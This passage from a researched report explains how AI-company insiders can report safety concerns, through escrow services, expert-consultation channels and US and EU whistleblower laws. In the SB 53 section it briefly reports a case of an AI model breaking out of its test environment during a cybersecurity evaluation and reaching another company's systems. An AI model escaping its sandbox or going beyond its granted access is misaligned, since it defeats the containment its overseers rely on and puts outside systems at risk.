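- The deposit stays sealed unless a related one arrives, and then the lawyers get in touch.
- The deposit stays private, with a date stamp, in case the engineer wants it later. GIJN reported after the Safe's first year that this option was not yet working.

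When two sets of tags match, a lawyer decrypts both deposits to check that they concern the same thing, then contacts each person separately. Neither learns who the other is unless both agree to meet. They can go to a regulator, a member of Congress or a journalist, anonymously or by name, or do nothing.

Attorney-client privilege generally lets people keep their requests for legal advice out of court. Anyone who chooses one of the first two options confirms that they are seeking legal advice, which is meant to make the deposit privileged. The third option involves no such request, so a court might treat it differently. Privilege covers what the engineer told the lawyer but not the underlying facts, so a court could still make the engineer testify about the test.

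The engineer can withhold their name even from the lawyers but has to leave a contact address, such as a new encrypted email account. The lawyers aim to answer requests for advice within three business days, according to Psst's *Safe*, so someone with an urgent warning doesn't have to wait for a match.

The Safe would probably accept the engineer's concern. According to AIWI's profile *Psst*, the organisation takes cases in which nobody has broken a law if the public interest is strong, but it turns away individual employment disputes, classified information and bulk collections of documents.

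### Few people are waiting for a match

Jennifer Gibson of Psst told GIJN that the organisation received about 100 requests for support in its first year, including 55 deposits in the Safe. The system had found at least one match. Psst does not seem to have published newer figures or said how many depositors work at AI developers.

Most people wanted to speak to a lawyer immediately. If that was true of the 55 depositors, fewer than 28 were waiting for a match. With so few people drawn from the whole technology industry and the US government, one match is about as much as anyone could expect.

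A small pool of depositors makes the engineer less likely to get a match. In the earlier simulation, at least one of the two likely colleagues also deposited a report 26% of the time, assuming both knew about the escrow and would use the same one. If each has only a 50% chance of knowing about the Safe, the chance of a match falls to 14%, and if each has a 10% chance, it falls to 3%. A second matching service would lower the chance further if it split the depositors.

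Insiders can also go to the press. In spring 2026, AIWI published six named cases from AI and large technology companies, along with 16 in which insiders raised concerns anonymously. It found the anonymous cases through journalists' reports, so it would have missed anyone who went quietly to a lawyer.

### The Microsoft group

Psst's first case involved former Microsoft employees who disclosed that the company was pitching AI to oil companies while promoting it as a way to cut carbon emissions. Drilled, a climate news outlet, traces their group back to 2017, when Holly Alpine and Drew Wilkinson brought together a few colleagues who cared about sustainability. Early the next year, Microsoft made the group part of its official programme for employee communities. The group eventually had nearly 10,000 members.

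According to Heated, Alpine learned about the oil contracts about a year before her husband Will, who worked on Microsoft's AI platform. She resigned in January 2024. In her resignation email, quoted in REDD-Monitor's *Microsoft won’t save the planet*, she wrote that helping to maximise oil production was "negating all of our good work". That September, she explained her decision under her own name in *I loved my job at Microsoft, but I had to resign* (Alpine, 2024). Psst also helped bring the story to The Atlantic.

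Gibson told TIME that being a group had helped because Microsoft couldn't immediately identify who had supplied the information, so it couldn't go after one person. Members also had each other to talk to. Alpine gained little from the anonymity, because she had already resigned and gave her name.

Alpine's article appeared four months before the Safe opened, and she had met like-minded colleagues through a Microsoft-approved community, so the Safe did not bring these people together. Microsoft had also announced dozens of deals with oil and gas producers, so outsiders could check part of the story without inside documents.

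Staff at an AI developer could form a similar group on a topic such as testing standards. The engineer would then have some idea whom to approach, and US labour law may protect some joint action of this kind. But managers could see who had joined, and a colleague interested in testing standards might not back a report.

### Asking an expert without revealing the secret

Some insiders mainly want to know whether they are right to worry. AIWI runs a service for them called Third Opinion, which does not match reports. AIWI's *Third Opinion* gives the example of Tom, who works for an invented company that does not publish its model tests. Tom wants to know whether this is a problem without revealing his employer's practice.

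1. Tom submits a question through an anonymous GlobaLeaks form, which opens only over the Tor network, a system that hides a user's location. He initially asks whether his lab should publish its tests.
2. AIWI's staff arrange an anonymous call and help him reword the question. They settle on asking what should determine whether a lab publishes test results, and what leading labs have done.
3. They recruit independent experts for this question, including two whom Tom suggests. The experts must accept confidentiality terms before seeing it.
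4. The answers arrive over about three weeks, and Tom can ask follow-up questions.
5. AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity.

The engineer would have to word the question carefully. AIWI suggests considering whether a knowledgeable member of the team who read it could tell where it came from. A question about leaving one failed cyberattack test out of a safety report would fail this check, because the manager would recognise it. A question about how developers should choose which results to publish would pass, but the answers would be less specific.

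An expert's answer could make the engineer less uncertain about whether the missing result amounts to wrongdoing. It would not corroborate the report, because the expert doesn't know whether the result is really missing. But it might help a board member who accepts that the result is missing and wants to know whether that matters.

AIWI does not promise to find an expert or guarantee correct answers. Its *Contact Hub*, a directory of support organisations, warns people who ask AIWI for guidance not to describe their concern, because the conversation is not legally privileged and could come out in court. A lawyer can consult technical experts under privilege, so an engineer who can't ask a question without revealing confidential details should go to a lawyer first. Psst can draw on AIWI's experts in such cases.

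The AIWI website still offered Third Opinion in July 2026. According to AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*, legal fees in retaliation cases are commonly $20,000 to $200,000. AIWI directs insiders to LASST, which pays legal costs in AI safety cases, and to Psst and The Signals Network, which can help with living expenses as well. This support lowers the financial cost for an insider who reports alone.

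### Splitting the trust between several parties

A person who uses the Safe has to trust Psst's lawyers, who can technically read every deposit at any time. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows*, by Venkat Arun and four colleagues, describes an escrow that doesn't rely on any one organisation. Several independent parties run it together, and no minority of them can read a report.

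The method rests on secret sharing. Suppose there are three parties and the secret is the number 7, which stands for the key that unlocks the engineer's report. The engineer's software picks a random number, say 3, and calculates three shares:

- Party 1 gets 7 + 3 × 1 = 10.
- Party 2 gets 7 + 3 × 2 = 13.
- Party 3 gets 7 + 3 × 3 = 16.

Party 1 can't work out the secret from 10, because it doesn't know the random number. But if parties 1 and 2 compare shares, the difference gives the random number, 3, and 10 − 3 gives the secret. Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about the secret. With nine parties, five would have to combine their shares to read anything.

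Employees first register by proving their real identity, and the software gives them one-time keys. To file a report, the engineer sends it over an anonymous connection, along with shares of the key, shares of a coded label and a release threshold. The parties then jointly turn each label into a scrambled code that is the same for identical labels, so they can spot matches without reading the labels. Once enough reports match, a majority of the parties combine their shares and send the reports and the names to an authority chosen in advance.

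Arun and colleagues expected the accused to attack such a system. A manager might file a fake report against themselves to find out whether a real one exists, and set the threshold at 99 so that the fake would never be released. The design prevents this by comparing only reports that are waiting for the same number of further matches. The manager would have to choose the same threshold as the engineer, and a match would release the manager's name too. With a threshold of two, the manager could still trigger the release of the engineer's report, but the authority would learn who had done it.

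They also suggest thresholds of 50 or more supporters for accusations against an employer, since one or two may offer little protection. That could suit a complaint about something that affects hundreds of employees, like OpenAI's exit agreements, but not the engineer's complaint.

Nobody seems to have deployed the design. Arun and colleagues tested a prototype on up to nine cloud servers, from Virginia to Mumbai, with a database of a million invented reports. Registration took tens of seconds, which is acceptable for something people do rarely. The practical obstacles are harder to overcome. Someone who downloads special reporting software, or registers only when they need the system, may reveal that they plan to report. A developer could enrol all new staff on their first day, but then the system would depend on the company's cooperation. Depositors also can't always withdraw a report.

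Psst has been working on something similar with Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab. Nora Trapp, an engineer there, describes a prototype called the Rendezvous Protocol. The depositor's device encrypts a report so that only Psst's lawyers can open it, then splits the encrypted text among independent servers. The servers send their pieces to the lawyers only when enough reports have the same tags. Even if the servers' operators combined the pieces, they would have only encrypted text.

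The lab also considered running the matching inside a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't inspect. Depositors could check which program was running there, but they would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and some manufacturers' chips have had security flaws.

Psst advertised in 2026 for an engineer to build the next version on a contract of about three months (*About Us*). In December 2026 its website still described automatic matching as a feature of upcoming versions, so Psst's lawyers presumably still match reports by hand.

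| Channel | Who could read a lone report | Available in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Psst Safe | Psst's lawyers | Yes |
| Third Opinion | AIWI's staff and the chosen experts, but only a question without secrets | Yes, as of July |
| Rendezvous Protocol | Psst's lawyers, if enough servers also broke the rules | Prototype only |
| Secure allegation escrow | A majority of the parties acting together | Prototype only |

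### Vague concerns and missing pieces

The Applied Social Media Lab's prototype matches two reports if they have the same company tag and the same issue tag. The lab gives "AI safety" as an example of an issue tag, which at an AI developer could cover almost anything. If four employees of one developer deposit unrelated concerns, and each is equally likely to fall under any of six tags, there is a 72% chance that at least two will have the same tag. In the current Safe, a false match does little harm, because the lawyer who decrypts the deposits can see that they are unrelated and leave both depositors alone. But the lawyer will have read reports that were supposed to stay sealed.

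Narrow tags would also miss reports that cover different parts of the same story, which Psst was set up to match. Columbia Journalism Review's *Whisper Networking* (2025) recounts Gibson's example of three insiders at Meta who each had a different piece of information about how the company moderated posts on the war in Gaza. Each was working with a different journalist or campaign group, and the story never came out. A strict comparison might have missed the connection because their reports would not have described the same event.

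Somebody or something has to read the deposits to find links like these. Gibson told TIME that she had sketched a version in which a closed, secure language model would read them, and a human lawyer would see a report only after a match. Arun and colleagues point out that matches are harder to count under any looser comparison. The engineer's report might resemble the editor's because both concern the same document, and the editor's might resemble a third person's because both concern the review process, while the engineer's and the third person's reports have nothing in common. It is then unclear whether the engineer has one match or two, and whether a threshold of three has been reached.

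### Subpoenas and the people in charge

Anyone who can read a report can be pressured to hand it over. Psst promises to fight any such demand, but TIME notes that an opponent could sue for the key and that privilege only helps against people who respect the law. In a system split among several parties, an order against one of them would produce only useless shares, so a company would have to win in several courts, perhaps in several countries.

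The Safe's unencrypted labels are another weakness. Psst says an intruder in its database would see only garbled code, but that can't be true of the labels if they are stored there in readable form. A record that somebody in a particular department deposited a concern on a particular day could be enough to put the engineer under suspicion.

Depositors must also judge whether the people in charge are independent. In August 2025, Psst had five employees and received money from a private technology foundation and individual donors (Jones, 2025, *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*). Columbia Journalism Review reported that the founders declined to name the individual donors. They may have good reasons, but a depositor can't rule out that a donor has a stake in the company being reported.

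### Infiltrators and friends

The lab built several tools that would let depositors prove where they work without giving their names. In one, the engineer sends a computer-generated grocery list from a work email address to a personal one. The company's mail server automatically adds a digital signature, which shows that the sender has an address there. But a security team that knew about the tool could search outgoing mail for such lists, so the tool may be riskier than it looks.

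Trapp reports that Psst's experience suggests outsiders rarely pose as insiders, and that lawyers or journalists would catch the fakes. The manager is a more serious threat because they actually work there. They could deposit a vague concern about the same safety report and ask to be contacted after a match. Psst would not reveal the engineer's name, but the manager would infer from a lawyer's call that one of three people had probably made a deposit. The lawyers should therefore question both depositors closely before telling either that there is a match.

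Keeping matched depositors apart also helps detect collusion, because the lawyers can take separate accounts and compare the details before the depositors meet. This may expose a false story, unless the two colleagues prepared it carefully.

The lawyers may also face a conflict of interest. If the engineer is matched with the editor who compiled the report, the editor may be partly responsible for the omission. Advice that helps one could harm the other, so they might need different lawyers.

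### Sharing secrets with outsiders

An employee who uses any of these channels has to trust outsiders with something the company probably considers confidential. Hush Line's *Submit a message to Jennifer Gibson*, a contact page on the platform that the Safe uses, advises people not to take confidential information from work before talking to a lawyer. It also warns that people in the United States can sometimes lose legal protection by going to a journalist first.

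The engineer could start by depositing a sentence saying that a published safety report omits a relevant test result. That is enough for the lawyers to look for a match and give initial advice. The engineer can leave the logs where they are, which also keeps details of how the model carries out cyberattacks out of another database that someone might steal.

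## Which laws protect a person who reports alone and inside the company?

Suppose the engineer signs a report telling the manager that the published safety report leaves out a bad test result, and the company dismisses the engineer a month later. None of the laws discussed here requires a second witness, so the engineer could qualify for protection despite reporting alone. But the United States has no general law protecting private-sector employees who report wrongdoing. State laws differ, and federal laws protect reports on particular subjects, such as fraud against shareholders. The European Union has a broader directive, which each member state implements through its own law.

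The table compares the main laws and the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in the U.S. Senate but that Congress has not passed.

| Law | Whom it protects | Does telling a manager count? | Does a danger count if nobody broke a law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Any employee | Yes | No |
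| California's SB 53 | Employees who work on the most serious AI risks | Yes | Only if it is catastrophic |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Current and former employees, some contractors | Yes | Yes, if it is substantial and specific |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of publicly traded companies and of their contractors | Yes | No |
| Dodd-Frank Act | People who have reported to the SEC | Not by itself | No |
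| EU Whistleblower Directive | Almost anyone who learns of a breach through work | Yes | Only if the conduct defeats the purpose of EU rules |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Yes | Yes, if the company did not respond appropriately |

### Telling the manager

California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, protects an employee who gives information to a government agency, to someone with authority over them, or to another employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The engineer's manager fits this description, even though the manager already knows about the omission. In a 2023 case about a bartender who had complained to a nightclub's owner about unpaid wages, the California Supreme Court held that a complaint can be a protected disclosure even if the recipient already knows about the problem.

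The section also protects people whom the employer merely suspects of reporting. If the engineer reports anonymously and the manager wrongly blames the editor, the editor may have a claim too.

A report to the board is less certain to be protected. An outside director isn't an employee, so the engineer would have to argue that the director has authority over them. Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI gave him a formal warning for taking his security memo to board members, so the uncertainty matters in practice. The engineer could avoid the problem by sending the report to the manager or the legal department too.

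The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 federal law on financial regulation, does not protect people from retaliation if they report only inside the company. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, told senior managers that he suspected violations of securities law. The company fired him, and he sued under Dodd-Frank, which offers double back pay. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the Act's protection did not cover him because he had not reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under the SEC's current rules, a person must report to the agency in writing before the retaliation happens to qualify for this protection.

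People who tell their employer first, as insiders usually seem to do, have no Dodd-Frank protection against retaliation until they contact the SEC. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects internal reports, but the employee must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days of the retaliation. Paul Somers, whose Dodd-Frank claim the Supreme Court rejected in 2018 because he had reported only internally, had missed that deadline.

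New York's Labor Law 740 has nearly the opposite rule. Someone must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public agency. An exception applies if the employee reasonably believes that a supervisor already knows about the problem and won't fix it, which describes the engineer's situation well.

The EU Whistleblower Directive lets people report internally or go straight to an authority. Employers with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months.

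SB 53 also requires a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The developer must send the reporter monthly updates and inform its officers and directors of reports every quarter, leaving out any who are accused. So a report about the manager's omission should eventually reach the directors even if the engineer never contacts one.

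### Whether anyone must have broken a law

Section 1102.5 protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the information they report shows a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. In 2025, Bullock and Arnold called it the most important existing protection for whistleblowers at frontier AI companies. They wanted a new law mainly because Section 1102.5 is limited to lawbreaking.

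SB 53 added protection for reports of a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. This must be a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Only some kinds of incident count. A cyberattack counts if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, but it may not count if the model only plans the attack for a human hacker.

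This threshold excludes many serious dangers. The cyberattacks in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage, at most a tenth of what SB 53 requires, though they would also cripple critical infrastructure, which might injure enough people to qualify. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) give a real example in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. An OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They say it is unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who saw this coming and warned the government.

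But SB 53 also protects covered employees who report violations of the act itself. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, when they release a new frontier model. Frontier developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. If the engineer's test was part of a catastrophic risk assessment, leaving out the result may have violated the act.

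SB 53's biggest effect on the four employees may be that it makes section 1102.5 apply. An omission that violates SB 53 violates a state statute, so any employee who reports it can rely on section 1102.5, even if SB 53 doesn't cover their job, without having to show that 50 people might have died.

The argument has limits. SB 53's reporting duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so they could miss a dangerous model trained with fewer. A company might also say that the test was exploratory and never part of its formal assessment. The engineer could then point to other laws, such as those against deceiving consumers, but the report's connection to them would be weaker.

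SB 53 covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The bill as introduced also covered contractors and some unpaid advisers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. "Illusion" seems too strong for the engineer, whose job is to test for dangerous capabilities, but fairer for a contractor who does the same work.

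New York law gives more protection to an employee who can't name a violation. Since January 2022, section 740 has protected people who report what they reasonably believe is either a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Sayidali and colleagues identify New York as the exception, since most states protect only reports of legal violations. Section 740 helps staff at a developer's New York office, but an engineer in San Francisco probably can't use it.

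In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal. A law firm's summary on Mondaq lists the laws the office says it could enforce, including a state data security law and the federal law against hacking. From January 2027 the list will include the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish their safety measures and report incidents promptly. The office needs a legal basis to act on a report of unsafe conduct, but Section 740 protects the reporter from the employer even if the attorney general can't do anything about the danger.

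Sarbanes-Oxley covers reports of certain kinds of fraud and violations of SEC rules. It applies to publicly traded companies, including Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, and would apply to Anthropic and OpenAI once they list their shares. The engineer would need to reasonably believe that the omission was part of a fraud, for instance because investors relied on the safety report. That is easier to argue if the company has told investors that its safety testing is a commercial strength.

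The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Leaving a result out of the documentation that the act requires developers to give regulators could be a breach, though leaving it out of a public document isn't necessarily one. The directive also covers reasonable suspicions, potential breaches and attempts to conceal breaches. It mainly helps people who work in an EU country, because national courts apply it through national law.

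### When the reporter is wrong

All of these laws can protect someone who turns out to be mistaken. The test is usually reasonable belief, or "reasonable cause to believe" in California and "reasonable grounds" in the EU. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the employee must have actually believed the conduct was illegal, and a person with the same training and knowledge could reasonably have believed it too.

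This can be demanding for an expert. If any competent engineer would have seen that a broken script made the test fail, the engineer's belief may not be reasonable, even though the editor could reasonably have believed the same thing. Checking the logs before reporting therefore strengthens the legal claim as well as the report. A colleague's agreement would also help show that the belief was reasonable, but it isn't necessary.

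The wording of a law can determine whether a person who reports wrongdoing is protected. Before 2022, New York's section 740 protected employees only if a violation had actually occurred and also endangered the public. An engineer who misread the law could lose all protection, however careful they had been. Advice about New York written before the 2022 change may be out of date.

A reporter can win a retaliation case without proving they were right about the safety report. A court could find that the manager had a good reason to omit the result and still find that the company broke the law by firing the engineer for asking about it.

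### Who has to prove what

Companies rarely admit that they dismissed someone for reporting, so the outcome often depends on who has the burden of proof. In California the engineer would have to show that the report was probably a contributing factor, meaning it played some part in the dismissal. The company would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway for a legitimate reason. SB 53 and Sarbanes-Oxley use the same two steps.

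Suppose a jury decides the report played a part in the firing, but thinks there is a 65% chance the company would have fired the engineer anyway for copying test logs. If the company only had to show that this was more likely than not, it would win. Clear and convincing evidence is a higher standard, which courts don't define as a percentage, but if the jury takes it to mean roughly 75%, the company loses.

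Since 2024, section 98.6 of California's Labor Code has also presumed retaliation if an employer acts against a worker within 90 days of a protected disclosure, unless the employer rebuts the presumption. This would help the engineer dismissed a month after reporting, but an employer could avoid the presumption by waiting until the fourth month.

*Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) is the leading Supreme Court case on the burden of proof under Sarbanes-Oxley. Trevor Murray, who wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS, told his supervisor that the trading desk was pressing him to skew his research. UBS dismissed him in 2012, saying that it was cutting costs. A jury awarded him about $900,000, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told the jury that Murray had to prove retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that an employee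 doesn't have to prove such intent, only that reporting the wrongdoing contributed to the employer's decision.

The ruling didn't end Murray's case. In 2025, thirteen years after he was fired, the appeals court ordered a new trial because it found that the judge had defined "contributing factor" too loosely.

New York's section 740 doesn't contain the contributing-factor test, and courts have generally expected the employee to show that the report was the decisive reason for the employer's action. Dodd-Frank doesn't set out a special test either. The EU's directive is the most favourable to employees. Once employees show that they reported and then suffered harm at work, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it acted for other, justified reasons.

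These rules help only if the report was protected. Sayidali and colleagues cite OpenAI's dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister, who had opposed the planned adult mode, as an example of how hard retaliation is to prove. Under the California test, OpenAI would have had to show clearly that it would have dismissed her over the discrimination complaint even if she had never objected to the product. But she would first have had to show that she reasonably believed the product would break a law.

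### The colleague who confirms the report

Suppose the company's lawyer opens an inquiry and asks the colleague who checked the analysis whether the engineer is right. The colleague says yes and later loses a promotion.

In California, the colleague has also disclosed information to someone with the power to investigate, even though the lawyer had already heard it from the engineer. But the colleague's protection depends on their own belief about whether the conduct was illegal. Someone who says "that test result is real, and I think leaving it out was illegal" has a much better claim than someone who says "that test result is real, but I don't see the problem." The second answer might help the board more because it comes from someone who isn't criticising the company, but the person who gave it may have no legal protection.

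Sarbanes-Oxley expressly protects employees who assist an internal investigation run by someone with authority to look into misconduct, as long as they reasonably believe that the conduct was one of the kinds of fraud the law lists. A neutral witness may have trouble meeting that requirement.

The EU's directive has the clearest rule. It protects "facilitators", who help someone report in a work-related context, and colleagues who might suffer retaliation because of their connection to the reporter. A colleague who helps the engineer describe the test doesn't need to file a report to be protected. The directive also protects people who reported anonymously and were later identified.

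Colleagues who explain why they stayed silent for a month can still be protected, because none of these laws requires a witness to speak promptly. But protection from retaliation doesn't excuse a person's own conduct. If the editor knew the result was missing and agreed to hide it, the company may be able to discipline the editor for that, as long as the omission isn't a pretext for punishing the confirmation.

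### Complaining alone and complaining together

The US National Labor Relations Act also protects "concerted activity", in which employees act together to improve their working conditions, whether or not they belong to a union. A person who complains alone can have less protection under the Act than two people who make the same complaint.

In the leading case, Meyers Industries fired Kenneth Prill, a truck driver who had complained about faulty brakes, refused to drive the truck after an accident and asked a state agency to inspect it. In 1984 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, decided that the act did not protect him because he had acted only for himself, although another driver had complained about the same truck. The Board reaffirmed the decision in 1986.

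Under the *Meyers* decisions, an employee acts in concert when they act with others or on their authority. An employee acting alone can also qualify by trying to start or prepare for group action, or by bringing a shared complaint to management. The Board narrowed its reading of the rule in 2019, then returned to considering all the circumstances in *Miller Plastic Products* (2023). The Board's majority tends to change with the presidency, so the wider reading may not last, but the distinction between individual and group complaints has survived since the 1980s.

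So the engineer might gain protection by asking the colleague, "Should we raise this together?", even if the colleague says no. The engineer would give up some secrecy by asking. If the colleague agrees, a joint email to the manager would be better evidence of concerted activity than two separate emails.

The larger obstacle is the subject of the complaint, because the National Labor Relations Act protects activity about pay, safety at work and other conditions of employment. In a 2004 case, *Orchard Park Health Care Center*, nursing home employees called a state hotline about excessive heat. The National Labor Relations Board held that the act didn't protect them, because they had called out of concern for the residents. A complaint that a safety report misleads the public could fail for the same reason. Complaints about OpenAI's old exit agreements, a ban on discussing safety concerns with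 colleagues, or the punishment of a critic would fit the act much better, since these affect the employees themselves.

The act excludes supervisors, so the manager could not use it. Employees have only six months to file a charge. For most AI insiders, the act usefully supplements whistleblower law but does not adequately replace it.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The bill would fill the main gap in federal law by protecting people who tell a supervisor, a regulator, law enforcement or Congress about an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". Reports to the media or a campaign group wouldn't be protected. Bullock and Arnold welcome this limit because it protects trade secrets, and they expect reports of highly speculative future harms wouldn't be protected either.

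The security provision would have fit Aschenbrenner's memo. It covers any security lapse that could let someone, including a foreign government, steal state-of-the-art AI technology, and it doesn't require a violation of law or proof of serious danger. He would still have had to show that the board members "worked for" the company and had authority to act, or that he reasonably believed so. The bill wouldn't have protected him for sharing a planning document with outside researchers.

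An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a critique from AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, want Congress to delete the words about responding. They say the words are unprecedented in federal whistleblower law, that nobody knows what an appropriate response is, and that an employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. They also think an employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate.

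They may overstate the burden. The bill protects a person who "reasonably believes" that the conduct is an AI violation, so the employee should need only a reasonable belief that the company responded badly. A token gesture by the company wouldn't automatically defeat the claim. But the bill's wording creates a difficulty for a first reporter. If an engineer finds a danger nobody else knows about and tells a manager that afternoon, the company hasn't yet had a chance to respond. A court might decide that the engineer has reported a danger but no violation. Someone who raised the same danger a month later, after the company had had time to respond, would have a stronger claim.

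This is less of a problem in the four-person example, because the company knew the result and published a document that omitted it. Deleting the words would still be a simple improvement. The law already protects federal employees who report a substantial and specific danger, without any test of the response.

Gitau and colleagues also object that the bill doesn't protect someone who assists another person's disclosure. The U.S. Senate text does protect people who assist official investigations and proceedings, such as those run by a regulator or Congress. A colleague who answers questions in the company's own inquiry might also qualify by giving information to someone with authority to act, provided they believe there was a violation. But the bill would let the company punish a colleague who only helps in the background, perhaps by finding the right log or reading a draft, even though such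 help makes a first report more accurate.

The bill's definition of a violation leaves out state law, so a breach of SB 53 wouldn't count unless it also broke federal law or posed a substantial danger. Gitau and colleagues recommend adding state AI laws and protecting staff at outside organisations that test models. An outside evaluator may be the only independent person who saw a bad test result, but the bill protects people only against an employer that pays them for their work, and the developer often doesn't pay outside evaluators.

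Under the bill, an employee who wins would get their job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. But many AI employees would lose more in equity than in salary. Gitau and colleagues point out that courts haven't settled how to treat unvested shares, and they recommend naming equity in the bill. They also recommend a 90-day presumption of retaliation like California's, and protection for employees whose visas depend on the employer.

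The bill's burden of proof favours the employee because it adopts the contributing-factor rules from a law for aviation workers. Its deadlines are less clear. An employee can sue up to six years after the retaliation, but only after complaining to the Labor Department and waiting 180 days without a final decision. The bill borrows its procedures from the aviation law, which gives people 90 days to make that complaint. Unless Congress clarifies the text, an employee who relies on the six-year figure could miss the 90-day deadline.

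### Where the bill stands

As of early December 2026 the bill isn't law. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons tried to attach nearly identical protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Congressional Record (2026) lists their proposal as amendment 6115, submitted on 24 June and "ordered to lie on the table", meaning it was available for a vote but had not received one. Sayidali and colleagues say this version improves on existing law by covering contractors as well as employees, though the 2025 bill already covered independent contractors.

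The defence bill then stalled. According to the watchdog group POGO, the House passed its version 216 to 212 in July, but a 50 to 46 vote failed to bring the Senate's version to the floor. The Senate could therefore negotiate with the House using the text its committee wrote, without amendments from other senators. The whistleblower provisions could still become law if the negotiators add them.

Grassley also tried to pass the separate bill by unanimous consent in late September, a shortcut that any single senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described it as still pending on 5 November. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the future of the defence bill uncertain later that month, after Democrats won both chambers. If neither bill passes before the new Congress meets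 in January, sponsors will have to reintroduce the whistleblower provisions. The current sponsors come from both parties, which may help.

A third route is a package of AI bills from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The package came from a discussion draft, the U.S. House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which had a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the safety provisions went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan's office says would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

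If federal law displaced SB 53 without an equivalent duty to publish test results, the omission might no longer break any law, and section 1102.5 would then not protect the California engineer who reported it. If Congress wrote a similar duty into federal law, section 1102.5 would still apply, because it covers federal violations too.

### The four employees

If the four work in San Francisco for a large developer, the engineer's best claim is probably under section 1102.5, based on their belief that the omission broke SB 53's publication rules. The engineer should also be a covered employee under SB 53 because they run dangerous capability tests. The colleague who checked the analysis is in much the same position once they tell an investigator what they know and why they think the omission was illegal.

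The editor probably isn't a covered employee, because compiling a document is different from managing the risk it describes, but can rely on California's section 1102.5. That section also protects the manager, as an employee, if a senior executive ordered the omission and the manager objects. The engineer's report could make that objection more likely by giving the manager a reason to put it on record.

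The same engineer would have a weaker claim if the test fell outside the company's formal risk assessments, or if the model was too small for SB 53's publication rules. The report might then describe a danger but no violation, and the danger might not be catastrophic. In New York, the engineer would still have protection. In Paris, protection would depend on whether the omission breached the AI Act, but the colleague who helped would be better protected than in either American city.

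The wording of an engineer's complaint can matter as much as what happened. "I'm uncomfortable with the safety report" may give the engineer no protection. "The published report omits the result of this test, and I believe SB 53 required us to include it" identifies a record and a law, and makes clear to the manager that the engineer is making a legal complaint. Copying the legal department would make it harder for the company to say later that it didn't know. An engineer who is unsure which law applies would benefit from an hour with a lawyer before sending the email.

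## Can the law grant immunity, or an advantage, to whoever comes first?

Retaliation laws restrict how an employer treats someone who reports, but a company that loses a retaliation case can still sue the employee over what the report revealed. Immunity prevents a lawsuit or prosecution, either for the report or for the reporter's own part in the wrongdoing. The engineer, who only ran the test, mainly needs immunity for the report. The editor, who put together a document with a result missing, may also want immunity for that.

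Some laws favour whoever reports first, by paying them or not prosecuting them. These rules could offset the disadvantage of reporting first, but most apply only to crimes or fraud.

### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that a company makes reasonable efforts to keep secret and that is valuable because it is secret. An unpublished test result could qualify. An employee who wrongly reveals a trade secret risks a lawsuit, and stealing one for someone else's economic benefit is a federal crime with a maximum sentence of ten years.

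Since 2016, section 1833(b) of the US criminal code has given immunity from liability under any federal or state trade secret law. The text, in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, covers two situations:

- A person tells a government official or a lawyer in confidence, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.
- A person includes the secret in a court filing under seal, so that the public can't read it.

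According to the law firm Troutman, Congress wanted to stop employers from bullying whistleblowers with the threat of a theft lawsuit. In March 2018 a federal judge dismissed a company's trade secret claim in *Christian v. Lannett* because the disclosure was made to a lawyer. *Defend Trade Secrets Act First Claim Tossed Based on Whistleblower Immunity* (2018) describes this as apparently the first dismissal based on whistleblower immunity.

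The word "suspected" helps the engineer, because asking a lawyer whether the omission breaks SB 53 counts as investigating a suspected violation even if the answer is no. But someone who tells a regulator "this is legal but dangerous" probably has no immunity.

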